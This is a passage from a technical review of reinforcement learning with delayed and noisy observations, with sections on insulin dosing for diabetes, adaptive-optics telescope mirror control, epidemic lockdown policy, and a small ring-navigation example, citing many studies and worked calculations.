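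The experiment was also limited to a single virtual adult, and it removed sensor noise by setting the monitor's reading equal to blood glucose, which left no monitor lag to correct. It therefore tested the smoothing of past actions but not of past states. *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Gu, 2024) combined the effective dose with updates that add up several real rewards before using an estimate of later rewards. This suits a drug whose benefit comes many steps after the dose, and it led to faster learning and a higher return. But the paper used the same modified simulator and virtual patient, so its result doesn't show that the method works for other patients.

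### Is glucose plus active insulin enough?

Basu and colleagues argue that the latest glucose reading and the remaining active insulin are enough to account for insulin's prolonged effects. They contrast this with the agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which received four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses at five-minute intervals, or 96 numbers. The claim is right if active insulin decays exponentially and nothing else is hidden, but Fox and colleagues were solving a harder problem because their monitor was noisy and their agent got no information about meals.

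Two patients with the same glucose and the same active insulin can need different doses if one has just eaten. Suppose both have a reading of 140 mg/dL and no active insulin, but one is fasting with steady glucose, while the other has just eaten and their glucose is rising by 3 mg/dL per minute. Only the second needs a meal-sized dose, and the agent can use their earlier readings to tell them apart. Basu and colleagues' simulator had this problem because their agent received no information about meals. They list food as a separate source of partial observability, so their claim is best read as being about the doses alone.

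Fox and colleagues chose the four-hour history by experiment and processed it with recurrent networks. Across 30 virtual patients, their agents had a median clinical risk score of 4.24, compared with 8.34 for standard controllers. In more than 2.1 million simulated hours, total time in hypoglycemia fell from 4,610 days to 6 days. When meals came at more predictable times, the average risk fell by up to another 24%, so the agents were also learning when people tend to eat.

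*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) compresses the same four hours into 11 numbers. Nine are glucose readings spaced 30 minutes apart, and the other two estimate the insulin and carbohydrates still active, assuming that both decline linearly to zero over four hours. The agents learned offline, from recorded data rather than by trying out doses. They kept virtual patients' glucose in range 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the best alternative, with no increase in low-glucose events.

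The shorter list removes the need for a recurrent network but loses detail. If glucose rises for 15 minutes and then falls for 15, two readings half an hour apart can be identical. Fox and colleagues' window would show the rise and fall, which matters for correcting the monitor's lag. The shorter list also requires someone to report meals. The published scores don't show which history is better, because the two groups used different algorithms and gave their agents different information.

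Beolet and colleagues used records of real patients from a commercial closed-loop system and found that the best input for their agents was active insulin, active carbohydrates, the patient's total daily insulin, the time of day and one hour of past values. This suggests that summaries of insulin and food can replace most of the long history, but that recent readings are still useful. However, they tested the agents only on recorded data, not by having them treat patients.

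Differences between patients are harder to handle because they change the summary itself. If a patient's true $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the agent uses 0.8, then six steps after a dose of 5 units the agent counts 1.6 units as still active instead of 3.0, and is likely to give too much insulin. The agent can detect the error only from a longer record of how this patient responded to earlier doses. The record of doses may also be wrong, since a blocked pump can deliver less than the agent ordered.

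### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Basu, Kondrup and colleagues gave their agent recent sequences of glucose readings, doses and carbohydrate intakes instead of the single number Basu had used earlier. To avoid learning about each new patient from scratch, they grouped virtual patients by their response to the same small dose. A glucose model from a similar patient then helped the agent learn an effective policy faster. The model predicted the correct glucose range 91% of the time on data from real patients, but the dosing policies ran only in simulation.

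*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) also uses a history window, because the glucose monitor lags and insulin can take hours to absorb and clear. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, describes a system that instead divides the task between a method based on a Kalman filter, which detects unannounced meals, and a reinforcement-learning agent, which chooses the dose for them.

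Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a much longer history in *DiabAgent*. Their controller is a language model that reviews recent readings, active insulin and its own notes on how the patient responded on earlier days. It adapts through these notes, without changing the model's weights. They tested it on 212 simulated tasks with sensor errors, delays and unreported meals. In 28 tasks the difficulty was insulin from earlier doses, and in another 28 it was a pump that delivered too little. On a 100-point score for glucose control, the controller reached 73.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 making one decision an hour. OpenAPS, an open-source controller with fixed rules, scored 71.2 with a decision every 15 minutes. In further tests, keeping the notes improved control over several days.

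### Tests in people

*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which adults using OpenAPS, an automated insulin system, either continued or stopped announcing meals for 12 weeks. Those who stopped had glucose in range 66% of the time, compared with 69% for those who continued. OpenAPS doesn't use reinforcement learning, but without meal announcements it too must infer a meal from rising glucose while earlier insulin is still acting. Lal and colleagues note that because insulin acts slowly, such a system must respond quickly when glucose rises and cut back as soon as it stops rising.

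Hospital trials for type 2 diabetes often involve less frequent dosing decisions. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 inpatients to doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior physicians. Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the physicians, enough to show that the system was not inferior. The system recommended doses once a day, with physician approval, so the trial didn't test whether an agent can keep track of overlapping doses from minute to minute.

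A trial at the University of Virginia comes closer to that test. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes a plan for 16 adults with type 1 diabetes to use AIDANET, an existing automated system, with and without a dosing feature trained by reinforcement learning. The feature needs no input from the user. Participants use the system first under supervision and then at home with remote monitoring. In an earlier pilot with six adults, a compact neural-network version of AIDANET without the new feature kept glucose in range 67.7% of the time with no meal announcements, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026). The trial of the new feature was still recruiting when CenterWatch last updated its entry, *Safety and Feasibility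 of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, in May 2025.

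## Telescope mirrors controlled from late and noisy wavefront readings

Starlight reaches the top of the atmosphere in flat wavefronts. Pockets of warmer and cooler air then slow some parts of each wavefront more than others, which blurs the star's image in a telescope. Adaptive optics counteracts this with a deformable mirror, which many small actuators push and pull from behind. A wavefront sensor measures the distortion that remains after the light reflects off the mirror. A computer then adjusts the mirror, and the loop repeats hundreds or thousands of times a second.

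Astronomers need especially accurate correction to photograph planets around other stars, because a star can be a billion times brighter than its planet. If the mirror lags behind changes in the air, some starlight spills into a halo around the star and can hide the planet.

The standard controller, called an integrator, multiplies each reading by a fixed number, the gain, and adds the result to the mirror's current correction. This rule for changing the mirror is a memoryless policy.

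### Exposure, readout and mirror response

Astronomers measure the delay in frames, where one frame is the time between consecutive sensor readings. *Laboratory Experiments of Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Optics Control* (Nousiainen, Engler and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the delay for two systems. Even with instant electronics, the delay would be one frame. Half of it comes from the exposure, because the light in a reading is on average half a frame old when the exposure ends. The other half comes from the mirror holding each shape for a whole frame.

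The test bench ran at 350 frames a second, and camera readout, computation and mirror movement added only about 0.3 frames of delay. In SPHERE, a planet-imaging instrument on the Very Large Telescope, readout takes a full frame at the camera's highest speed, and the total delay is about 2.4 frames.

The exposure also smooths the signal. *Upgrading SPHERE with the second stage AO system SAXO+* (2024) models a reading as the average of the remaining distortion $e$ over the exposure time $T$:

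$$o(t) = \frac{1}{T} \int_{t-T}^{t} e(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Like the moving average in the tank, this averaging hides any vibration with a period of exactly $T$. Most disturbances are much slower. A 2-millisecond exposure weakens a vibration of 80 cycles per second (80 Hz) by only 4%, so its main effect is the half frame of delay. If the processing delay is a fraction of a frame, a reading can also blend neighbouring frames. *Control algorithms for dual-wavefront sensor single-conjugate adaptive optics* (2026) models this as a weighted average of the last two frames.

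The trade-off between noise and delay is worse for faint stars. A longer exposure reduces noise by collecting more light, but it adds delay and smoothing. Fowler, Jensen-Clem and colleagues therefore expect prediction to help most with faint stars (*Ground control to major time-lag*, 2026).

### What the latest reading leaves out

Consider a single point on the mirror. Let $w_t$ be the distortion from the air at step $t$ and $m_t$ the mirror's correction. The controller's action changes the correction, so $m_{t+1} = m_t + a_t$. The reading is the difference between distortion and correction $\Delta$ frames ago, plus noise:

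$$o_t = w_{t-\Delta} - m_{t-\Delta} + \varepsilon_t$$

A reading of 10 nanometres could come from a distortion of 10 and a flat mirror, or from a distortion of 500 and a correction of 490. To recover the full distortion, the controller has to add back the correction that was in place during the exposure, which it can calculate from its past commands. Astronomers call the result pseudo-open-loop data, because it estimates what the sensor would have measured without any correction.

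The controller would need its past commands even if the distortion never changed. Suppose the distortion stays at 100, the mirror starts flat, and readings arrive two frames late. The first reading is 100, and the controller correctly moves the mirror by 100. The next two readings were taken before this move, so they are also 100. An integrator with a gain of 1 would add 100 each time and push the mirror to 300. Engineers avoid this by keeping the gain below about 0.5 for a two-frame delay, which makes the mirror slower to correct for changes in the air.

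The ideal action brings the mirror to the distortion expected at the next step, $\hat w_{t+1}$. Leaving out the noise, this action is

$$a_t = o_t - (a_{t-\Delta} + \dots + a_{t-1}) + (\hat w_{t+1} - w_{t-\Delta})$$

The sum in the first brackets contains the moves that the reading doesn't yet reflect. To compute it, the controller needs only its last $\Delta$ actions, as with the delayed robots. The second brackets contain the change in the air since the exposure. The controller has to predict this from how the distortion changed before, which requires older readings and the commands that were in force at the time.

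The change is partly predictable because, over a few milliseconds, turbulence mostly drifts with the wind without changing its pattern. A single reading shows the pattern but not which way or how fast it is moving. On a 1.5-metre telescope with 15 actuators across the mirror, a wind of 30 metres per second moves the pattern 18 centimetres in 6 milliseconds, or nearly two actuator spacings.

Telescopes also vibrate. In 6 milliseconds, an 80 Hz vibration completes almost half a cycle, so a mirror that cancelled the distortion from 6 milliseconds ago would nearly double the vibration. If the vibration is steady and its frequency $f$ is known, two exact values are enough to predict the next one, with $T$ now the length of a frame:

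$$w_{t+1} = 2\cos(2\pi f T)\, w_t - w_{t-1}$$

Real telescopes have several vibrations at unknown frequencies, and the readings are noisy, so the controller needs a longer record.

### A window with a learned model

Nousiainen, Rajani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards on-sky adaptive optics control using reinforcement learning*, gave their controller a window of the last 15 readings and 15 commands. Their method, Policy Optimization for Adaptive Optics (PO4AO), trains two neural networks on this window: a dynamics model that predicts the next reading from the window and a proposed action, and a policy that chooses the action. In training, the policy and the model simulate four steps from a recorded situation, and the learner adjusts the policy to make the predicted readings smaller. The short horizon limits compounding errors, and averaging over five models makes it harder for the policy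 to exploit any one model's mistakes.

Engineers don't have to specify the delay's length for PO4AO, because the model learns from the record which command affects which reading. It also learns how the sensor responds. The pyramid sensor, a common type, underestimates the distortion by an amount that depends on how well the mirror is already correcting. This makes pseudo-open-loop data inaccurate, because the controller calculates them by adding the wrongly scaled reading to the mirror's correction.

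In simulations of an 8-metre telescope with a two-frame delay, PO4AO left 20 to 90 times less stray starlight near the star than a well-tuned integrator when the sensor was perfect, and 4 to 7 times less with a realistic pyramid sensor and a bright star. Nousiainen and colleagues also tested a window of 10 readings and commands in the laboratory on MagAO-X, an instrument for the Magellan telescope in Chile. With a simulated wind of 30 metres per second, the fluctuations in the stray light had 3 to 7 times less variance than with the integrator.

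In the 2024 bench tests, Nousiainen and colleagues used 32 readings and commands and added zero, one or two frames to the natural delay of about 1.3 frames. They tuned the integrator separately for each delay but kept PO4AO's settings the same. PO4AO reduced the variance of the remaining distortion by a factor of about three at all three delays.

### A recurrent controller with two inputs

Landman, Haffert and colleagues (2021), in *Self-optimizing adaptive optics control with Reinforcement Learning for high-contrast imaging*, argued against windows of past readings because they can become very long. They cite 2017 work by Guyon and Males, who used 800 past measurements to correct vibrations. A window that long takes more computation, and because it treats old and new readings equally, it can add noise unless training limits this. Landman and colleagues' controller uses recurrent memory instead.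 At each step it receives only the newest reading and the previous command, and it relies on its memory for earlier information.

They first controlled only tip and tilt, the overall slant of the wavefront, which shifts the whole image sideways. All their gains are relative to an integrator with the best fixed gain:

| Test | Delay | Disturbance | Reduction in remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
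| Simulation, no sensor noise | 3 frames | Three vibrations in each direction | Factor of 6 |
| Simulation, no sensor noise | 3 frames | Random turbulence | About 25% |
| Laboratory | 2–3 frames, varying | Three vibrations in each direction | Factor of 2.2 |
| Laboratory | 2–3 frames, varying | Random turbulence | About 25% |

The much larger gain against vibrations makes sense, since a steady vibration is predictable and most random turbulence isn't.

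The simulated controller removed a 13 Hz vibration less completely than faster vibrations. Landman and colleagues suggest this is because they trained the network on 50-millisecond sequences, while one cycle at 13 Hz lasts 77 milliseconds. Recurrent memory has no fixed cutoff, but the length of the training sequences can limit what the network learns to retain.

In another laboratory test, they trained the controller on a vibration whose strength and frequency changed at random between episodes. The controller then reduced vibrations across the whole tested range without further training, whereas an integrator with a fixed gain of 0.6 amplified the faster ones. The recurrent controller evidently used its memory to identify which vibration was present. PO4AO instead adapts by continually retraining its networks on recent data.

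In a simulation of a full mirror with 41 actuators across and a 2-millisecond delay, stray light close to the star was up to 100 times weaker. When the controller had to handle random wind speeds and directions, the improvement was smaller but still more than a factor of 10. These simulations used a noiseless sensor, so they don't show how well the memory averages out noise. Training for the steady wind took about four hours, including the optical simulation. In separate simulations, PO4AO began to outperform the integrator after 5,000 frames, or five seconds of telescope time.

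Pou, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Supervised and Reinforcement Learning for Predictive Control*, used a much shorter window of the newest reading and the last four commands. This resembles the augmented state for a pure delay, but here the commands also give a rough record of how the air has been moving, because each one was a response to the readings at the time. The controller outperformed traditional methods in simulation, and Pou and colleagues expect that longer histories of commands and readings could improve it.

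### Results on real stars

Nousiainen, Chambouleyron and colleagues (2026), in *On-sky demonstration of reinforcement learning for adaptive optics control*, report the first test of a reinforcement-learning mirror controller on the sky. They ran PO4AO on a 1.52-metre telescope in southern France at 500 frames a second, with a delay of three frames and a window of 64. They measured image quality by the Strehl ratio, which is the peak brightness of the star's image as a percentage of what a perfect telescope would give:

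| Night in 2025 | Star | PO4AO | Integrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June, first night | Vega | 12.1% | 10.5% |
| June, second night | Vega | 26.5% | 18.2% |
| June, second night | HD 177809 | 22.5% | 12.9% |
| June, second night | HR 8004 | 18.9% | 9.9% |
| September | Alpha Cassiopeiae | 13.3% | 8.0% |

On the first night, a faulty motor shook the telescope at about 80 Hz. The vibration peak left by PO4AO was 4.5 times lower than the integrator's. On the second night, PO4AO's relative advantage was larger on the two fainter stars than on Vega. This could be because PO4AO averaged noise better, or because the integrator's gain stayed at 0.4 when a lower gain might have suited faint stars better.

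The September comparison was fairer, because the integrator had a hand-tuned gain and less computing delay than PO4AO. PO4AO still gave a sharper image, but the sensor readings showed little difference between the two. Nousiainen and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy and said confirming the result would take more nights.

They also fitted a simple linear rule to PO4AO's commands from that night. The latest reading and the one before it had weights of opposite sign, as in the tank's two-reading inversion. Each actuator's command also depended on readings from neighbouring actuators, mostly along one direction, which was probably the wind's. Readings up to about eight frames old clearly influenced the commands, but eight is a rough figure because the fit left out past commands, which carry some of the same information. The team had chosen the window of 64 on the first night, when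 the vibration was strong.

Other controllers use a history without reinforcement learning. Haffert, Males and colleagues (2026), in *On-sky demonstration of self-learning predictive control with MagAO-X*, fitted a linear model to 10 past readings and commands at 2,000 frames a second. They trained it on 1.5 seconds of data, then used it with an integrator to control tip and tilt. Compared with an integrator alone, this reduced the image's jitter from 1.29 to 0.85 milliarcseconds and raised the Strehl ratio by 15.3%. The team repeatedly switched the predictor on and off, and the image improved each time the predictor was on, so changes in the weather are unlikely to explain the improvement.

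Besides using more history, a controller can deal with vibrations by measuring them directly. Haffert and colleagues report that about a third of MagAO-X's remaining tip and tilt error follows vibrations of the telescope's structure. They plan to measure these with accelerometers, at up to 8,000 readings a second.

At the Keck Observatory in Hawaii, Fowler and colleagues used a linear predictor on pseudo-open-loop data. Mixed with an integrator, the predictor reduced the median wavefront error by 20%, from 57.8 to 46.1 nanometres. The Strehl ratio was about 46% with or without the predictor. They had expected this reduction to raise the ratio by at most 1.5 percentage points, and errors that the sensor can't detect also limited the image.

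### How much of the gain comes from the history

PO4AO might beat an integrator even with a short history, because it also combines readings from neighbouring actuators, adjusts its gain for different patterns of distortion and compensates for the sensor's errors. Comparing it with an integrator therefore can't show whether it needs a long history.

The best evidence comes from the 2024 bench tests, where Nousiainen and colleagues trained PO4AO with windows of 4 to 128 frames after the same warm-up. Longer windows gave better results. The bench had a 16 Hz vibration, so one cycle took about 22 frames at 350 frames a second. With a 4-frame window, PO4AO left this vibration as strong as the integrator did. Windows of 32 and 64 frames reduced it partly, and a window of 128 frames, almost six cycles, reduced it most. The longest window didn't slow the control loop, but each round of training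 took 1.27 seconds instead of 0.78, which limits how quickly the controller can adapt to new conditions.

The 2022 simulations by Nousiainen and colleagues varied both the window and the size of the networks. The table gives the total squared residual for a bright star, which was 10,085 with the integrator:

| Readings and commands in the window | 32 filters per layer | 64 filters per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
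| 10 | 4,101 | 4,002 |
| 15 | 3,340 | 3,253 |
| 20 | 3,029 | 3,052 |
| 25 | 2,934 | 2,845 |

Extending the window from 10 to 15 frames reduced the residual by 19%, while doubling the number of filters reduced it by only 2%. The improvement from the longer window is therefore unlikely to come just from a larger network. Image quality barely differed among the eight versions, which had Strehl ratios between 95.6% and 95.8%, compared with 93.6% for the integrator.

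At Keck, Fowler and colleagues compared histories of 5, 8 and 10 frames and found that 10, the most their control computer allowed, worked best. But for the simulated robots with a pure delay, including actions older than the delay lowered the score. Old entries are more useful for a telescope because they help the controller average out noise and identify winds and vibrations.

These tests show that a longer history is better than a shorter one, but they always lengthen the records of readings and commands together. Neither Nousiainen's team nor Landman's reports training the same controller on the latest reading alone, and neither compares a window with recurrent memory on the same telescope. *Laboratory Demonstration of Optimal Identification and Control of Tip-Tilt Systems* (2022) tests the effect of past commands separately, though its controller is based on a Kalman filter rather than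 reinforcement learning. In simulation, that controller did better with past commands in its state than without them.

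## Epidemic control from case reports spread over many days

A health authority deciding whether to close schools would like to know how many people caught the disease today, but it can't find out for days. People fall ill some time after infection, then get tested, and then the laboratory reports the result. These steps take longer for some people than for others, so people infected on the same day appear in the reports on different days.

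Let $i_t$ be the number of infections on day $t$, and let $p_k$ be the fraction that reach the reports $k$ days later. The expected number of reports on day $t$ is then

$$o_t = \sum_k p_k\, i_{t-k}$$

This is a convolution, and its kernel is the distribution of reporting delays. Suppose 20% of infections reach the reports after two days, 50% after three and 30% after four. If there are 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800 infections on days 0 to 4, the number of reports on day 4 is

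$$0.2 \times 200 + 0.5 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 100 = 120$$

A steady 120 infections a day also gives 120 reports a day. The authority should tighten restrictions at once in the growing epidemic, because today's infections are already almost seven times the reported number, but it may be able to leave restrictions unchanged in the steady one. A memoryless policy has to respond the same way in both cases.

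The authority can distinguish the two epidemics by using earlier reports. If there were also 100 infections a day before day 0, the growing epidemic produced 100 reports on day 3 and the steady one produced 120. The next two daily counts in the growing epidemic will be 210 and 420 whatever the authority does on day 5, because those infections have already happened.

Two reports are not much evidence, though, because real counts vary by chance. Even if they varied no more than independent random events do, a steady epidemic with about 110 reports a day would show a rise of 20 or more on about 9% of days. The authority needs a longer run of reports. It also needs a record of its own restrictions, because nobody infected on day 3 or 4 is in the reports yet. A lockdown on day 3 would have greatly reduced new infections without changing the reports on day 4.

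### Estimating current infections

Epidemiologists often summarise the trend by the reproduction number $R_t$, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The epidemic grows if it is above 1. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, recommend this estimator for real-time use:

$$R_t = \frac{i_t}{\sum_s w_s\, i_{t-s}}$$

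Here $w_s$ is the probability that $s$ days pass between a person's infection and an infection they cause. If half of these intervals were one day and half were two, the growing epidemic would have $R_4 = 800 / (0.5 \times 400 + 0.5 \times 200) \approx 2.7$, and the steady one would have $R_4 = 1$. Real intervals are usually longer, but the calculation is the same.

The formula requires counts of new infections rather than reported cases. When Gostic and colleagues gave it the true daily infections from a simulated epidemic, its estimates followed even abrupt changes in transmission. With unadjusted reports, its estimates lag by roughly the mean delay between infection and report. Missing some infections does less harm if the reported fraction stays constant, because the fraction then cancels out.

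Gostic and colleagues compare three ways of estimating when infections occurred from reports. The simplest is to shift the reports back by the mean delay, which is 3.1 days in the example. This corrects the timing on average but doesn't remove the smoothing. It works reasonably well if delays are short and similar, but not for deaths, which follow infection after long and highly variable delays.

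Another method subtracts a randomly drawn delay from the date of each report. This makes the smoothing worse, although it looks more realistic. If 100 people catch the disease on one day and their reports are spread over three days, subtracting random delays spreads the estimated infections over five days, with daily counts of 6, 25, 38, 25 and 6.

Deconvolution can undo the smoothing. With the delays above, the authority could solve for the newest infections that have begun to appear in the reports:

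$$i_{t-2} = \frac{o_t - 0.5\, i_{t-3} - 0.3\, i_{t-4}}{0.2}$$

As with the tank's thermometer, dividing by 0.2 amplifies the noise. Unlike the tank's formula, which used only readings, this one also uses the estimates for the previous two days, so each error carries into later estimates. If a single report is 10 too high, the estimates for successive days are off by +50, −125, +238 and −406, and the errors keep growing even if every later report is exact.

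Practical methods therefore don't solve the equation directly. They typically start with a guess at the infection curve, apply the delays to it, compare the result with the actual reports and adjust the guess. They repeat these steps but stop before the curve begins to fit the noise. Gostic and colleagues found that deconvolution recovered peaks and valleys best, but they warn that it is sensitive to the stopping rule and to errors in the assumed delay distribution.

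The last few days are the least certain because most of their infections have yet to reach the reports. Suppose, optimistically, that every report gave the date of infection. On day 4 of the growing epidemic, the authority would have these figures:

| Day of infection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True infections | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Reported by day 4 | 100 | 70 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

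The epidemic would seem to be dying out while it was doubling every day. Dividing the day 2 count by the fraction of reports expected so far corrects it, since $40 / 0.2 = 200$. But which cases get reported early varies by chance, so this estimate has a standard error of 28, compared with 6.5 for day 1. Days 3 and 4 have no reports to divide, so the authority has to forecast.

Some newer methods do all this in one model. They simulate how infections lead to reports and look for the infection histories that best explain the reports so far, much as a Bayes filter does with an enlarged state. The results still depend on the assumptions. *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of eight approaches on German COVID-19 data, whose estimates sometimes differed substantially, mostly because the approaches assumed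 different intervals between infections and smoothed by different amounts. Some real-time estimates also changed significantly once more data came in.

These problems can delay a lockdown by weeks. *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* (2025) simulated COVID-19 epidemics with a controller that uses a model to plan ahead. With realistic delays and under-reporting, the controller started lockdowns two to four weeks later than it did with perfect data, but the delay in ending them was less than a week. The difference may arise partly because case numbers are small when an outbreak begins, so chance variation hides more of the trend. Fixed triggers are less sensitive to bad data, but Beregi and Parag (2025), in *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, point out that such triggers often make restrictions last longer.

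### Policies that see the true number infected

A reinforcement-learning agent can't practise on real epidemics, and one epidemic is too short to learn from. Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, tried ordinary Q-learning on a single simulated epidemic with a decision every ten days. The agent had 30 chances to update a table of 800 values. It reacted too late and too weakly, and the simulated number of intensive-care patients rose above the real peak.

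Researchers therefore train agents on many simulated epidemics. The simulator tracks every infection, so the researchers have to decide how much of this information to give the policy.

Arango and Pelov (2020), in *COVID-19 Pandemic Cyclic Lockdown Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning*, give their agent only the true number of people currently infected. They argue that this number can be measured and is sufficient, because hospital numbers depend on it. But a real authority would have to estimate it from late reports. Hospital numbers also depend on past infections, since in their model patients enter hospital about five days after isolating and stay for about 14. The same number of infected people can therefore go with many more occupied beds when an outbreak is receding than when it is growing. Because the agent's penalty depends on those beds, the agent would need a history even if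 surveillance were perfect.

*EpidemiOptim* (Colas, Rouillon and colleagues, 2020) avoids the second problem by giving the policy the size of every group in its model, including people who are infected but not yet infectious and undetected cases. This makes value learning much easier to justify, but no health authority has such data. The policy's score shows what might be possible with perfect surveillance, and there is no reason to expect the same score from a policy that has to rely on estimates.

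In *Exploring optimal control of epidemic spread using reinforcement learning*, Ohi, Mridha and colleagues (2020) give their agent a history of true numbers, including the active cases and the reproduction number, which it processes with a recurrent network. They tried several memory lengths and chose 30 days. A plausible reason is that infections in their simulator last 21 to 27 days, so a month of new cases shows roughly when current patients will recover. Late reports can't be the reason, because the agent received none.

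Some agents work with data that an authority would have. Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, review 13 studies, five of which use networks designed for sequences. In one, by Guo and colleagues, the agent receives known cases and its previous actions. In another, by Kompella and colleagues, the actor receives only test results, while the critic also receives the true infection numbers during training. The trained policy can therefore run without those numbers. Giving the actor and critic different information in this way also helped the delayed robots.

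### Treating reports as a delayed observation

Wan, Zhang and Song (2020) account for the delay explicitly in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*. They assume that people have a confirmed diagnosis nine days after becoming infectious and then stop infecting others. The number of infectious people today is therefore the number of new confirmed cases over the next nine days.

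The newest value the agent can calculate is therefore nine days old. As with the delayed robots, the agent simulates forward from that value, using the restrictions in force since then, and treats the result as the present state. It gets the transmission rate under each level of restrictions from a model that it refits as new data arrive.

This makes much better use of the data than acting on the latest report, but it replaces a distribution of delays with its average. In the example at the start of this section, assuming a fixed delay of three days would turn the reports of 100 and 120 into infections of 100 on day 0 and 120 on day 1. Continued growth of 20% a day would then give 207 infections on day 4, when there were 800. The error should be smaller for Wan and colleagues, because they add up cases over nine days and estimate transmission from longer records in six Chinese cities.

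They tested the agent on simulated COVID-19 epidemics in those cities, where it generally achieved a better trade-off between infections and economic costs than several fixed rules. The results held up when they assumed delays of 7 to 11 days, and got only slightly worse when the simulated disease had an incubation period that the agent's model lacked.

That is some evidence that the fixed delay is tolerable. In the simulator, each infectious person has the same chance of a confirmed diagnosis every day, so the delays vary. But everyone eventually gets a diagnosis, and diagnostic testing never changes. The simulations therefore provide little evidence of how the policy would perform with undetected cases or a sudden shortage of tests.

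### Rewards that depend on several past states

Even when reports aren't late, an agent controlling an epidemic may need a history, because the social and economic damage from today's restrictions can depend on how long they have lasted. A second month of lockdown may do more damage than the first.

Iannucci and colleagues use a reward that penalizes restrictions more the longer they last. Their agent chooses among four levels of restrictions, and the penalty depends on $\ell_t$, the number of consecutive days with restrictions at least as strict as today's. Each day of full lockdown adds a penalty of $800\,\ell_t$, multiplied by a weight. With their lowest weight of 0.2, the first ten days add 8,800 and the next ten add 24,800, while 1,000 intensive-care patients over ten days add 10,000. The best decision can therefore depend on how long restrictions have lasted, even when the state of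 the epidemic is exactly the same.

The reward no longer meets the MDP requirement that it depend only on the epidemic's state and the latest action. Iannucci and colleagues note that adding $\ell_t$ to the state would solve this, but they leave it out for simplicity.

Under this definition of $\ell_t$, the state needs a separate counter for each level above the lowest. Suppose one region has had ten days at level 3 followed by ten at level 4, and another has had ten days without restrictions followed by ten at level 4. Both now have $\ell_t = 10$. If they relax to level 3 tomorrow, the count becomes 21 in the first region and 11 in the second, because the first region's earlier days at level 3 count again.

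Other researchers have enlarged the state in this way. According to Bolshov and Chumachenko's review, Hu and colleagues give their agent the number of days in lockdown and the number of days in a severe situation. In the simulator that Colas and colleagues use, a lockdown reduces transmission in stages over several weeks, and the agent's state includes the current stage.

Iannucci and colleagues' Q-learning agent uses a table of values with an even smaller input, the number of intensive-care patients sorted into 200 ranges. They acknowledge that this is not a Markov state and rely on experiments to show that the values converge. The converged values can still be wrong, because the entry for a full lockdown at 1,000 patients can average over new and old lockdowns, and over rising and falling epidemics.

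A filter partly makes up for this. Every ten days, it uses all the intensive-care data so far to estimate the hidden numbers of infected people and the transmission rates. The agent then learns a new table from 100-day simulations that start from those estimates. The history therefore influences the next decision through the starting point of the simulations, even though the policy sees only one number. Later decisions within each simulation don't have this advantage.

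### How far to trust the learned policies

Iannucci and colleagues tested their agents on 300 days of the pandemic in England, starting in August 2020. When the cost of restrictions had its lowest weight, both the Q-learning agent and a simpler rule with thresholds for intensive-care numbers led to fewer patients and a lower total cost than the government's actual decisions. But the patients were simulated, because nobody can observe what would have happened under other restrictions. The simulator's model was fitted to data from the whole period and was the same kind the agents used for planning, so it matched their model better than a real epidemic would.

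All of these lockdown studies tested their policies in simulation. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reports that the simulators differ so much that results are hard to compare between papers. It does describe one system that authorities used during the pandemic, but they used it to choose which travellers to test at 40 Greek border points, not to decide when to impose restrictions.

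None of the studies described here trains the same agent on late reports with and without a history. Wan and colleagues come closest by testing their agent against several fixed rules, one of which sets restrictions using only the previous day's new cases. Their agent generally did better than this rule for COVID-19, but the rule came close to some of the learned policies for a milder disease modelled on the 2009 influenza pandemic. The agent also had a model of the epidemic and adjusted its thresholds to each city, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from the history.

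## Locating a position on a ring from noisy beacons

Epidemic reports are late, smoothed and noisy, but observations in the small game RingWorld are only noisy. An agent moves around a ring of 12 positions and receives unreliable signals from four beacons. Because the game is small, a computer can calculate the exact belief at every step and compare it with what a recurrent memory stores. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to test an explanation for why a very simple kind of memory succeeds.

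### Two states that nearly always alternate

Zhao and colleagues' simplest example is a chain with two states and a sensor that reports the right state 90% of the time. At each step the chain switches to the other state with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. The figures below use $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so the chain switches 95% of the time. Their own simulations used values of $\varepsilon$ from 1/30 down to 1/250.

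Suppose the agent starts with even odds and the sensor reports state 1. The belief in state 1 is then 0.90. The chain will probably switch, so the predicted probability of state 2 at the next step is $0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86$. If the sensor now reports state 2, the two readings agree, and the belief in state 2 rises to

$$\frac{0.86 \times 0.9}{0.86 \times 0.9 + 0.14 \times 0.1} \approx 0.98$$

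If it reports state 1 again, the readings conflict, and the agent's belief in state 1 is only 0.59. A memoryless agent would have to treat both readings as 90% reliable.

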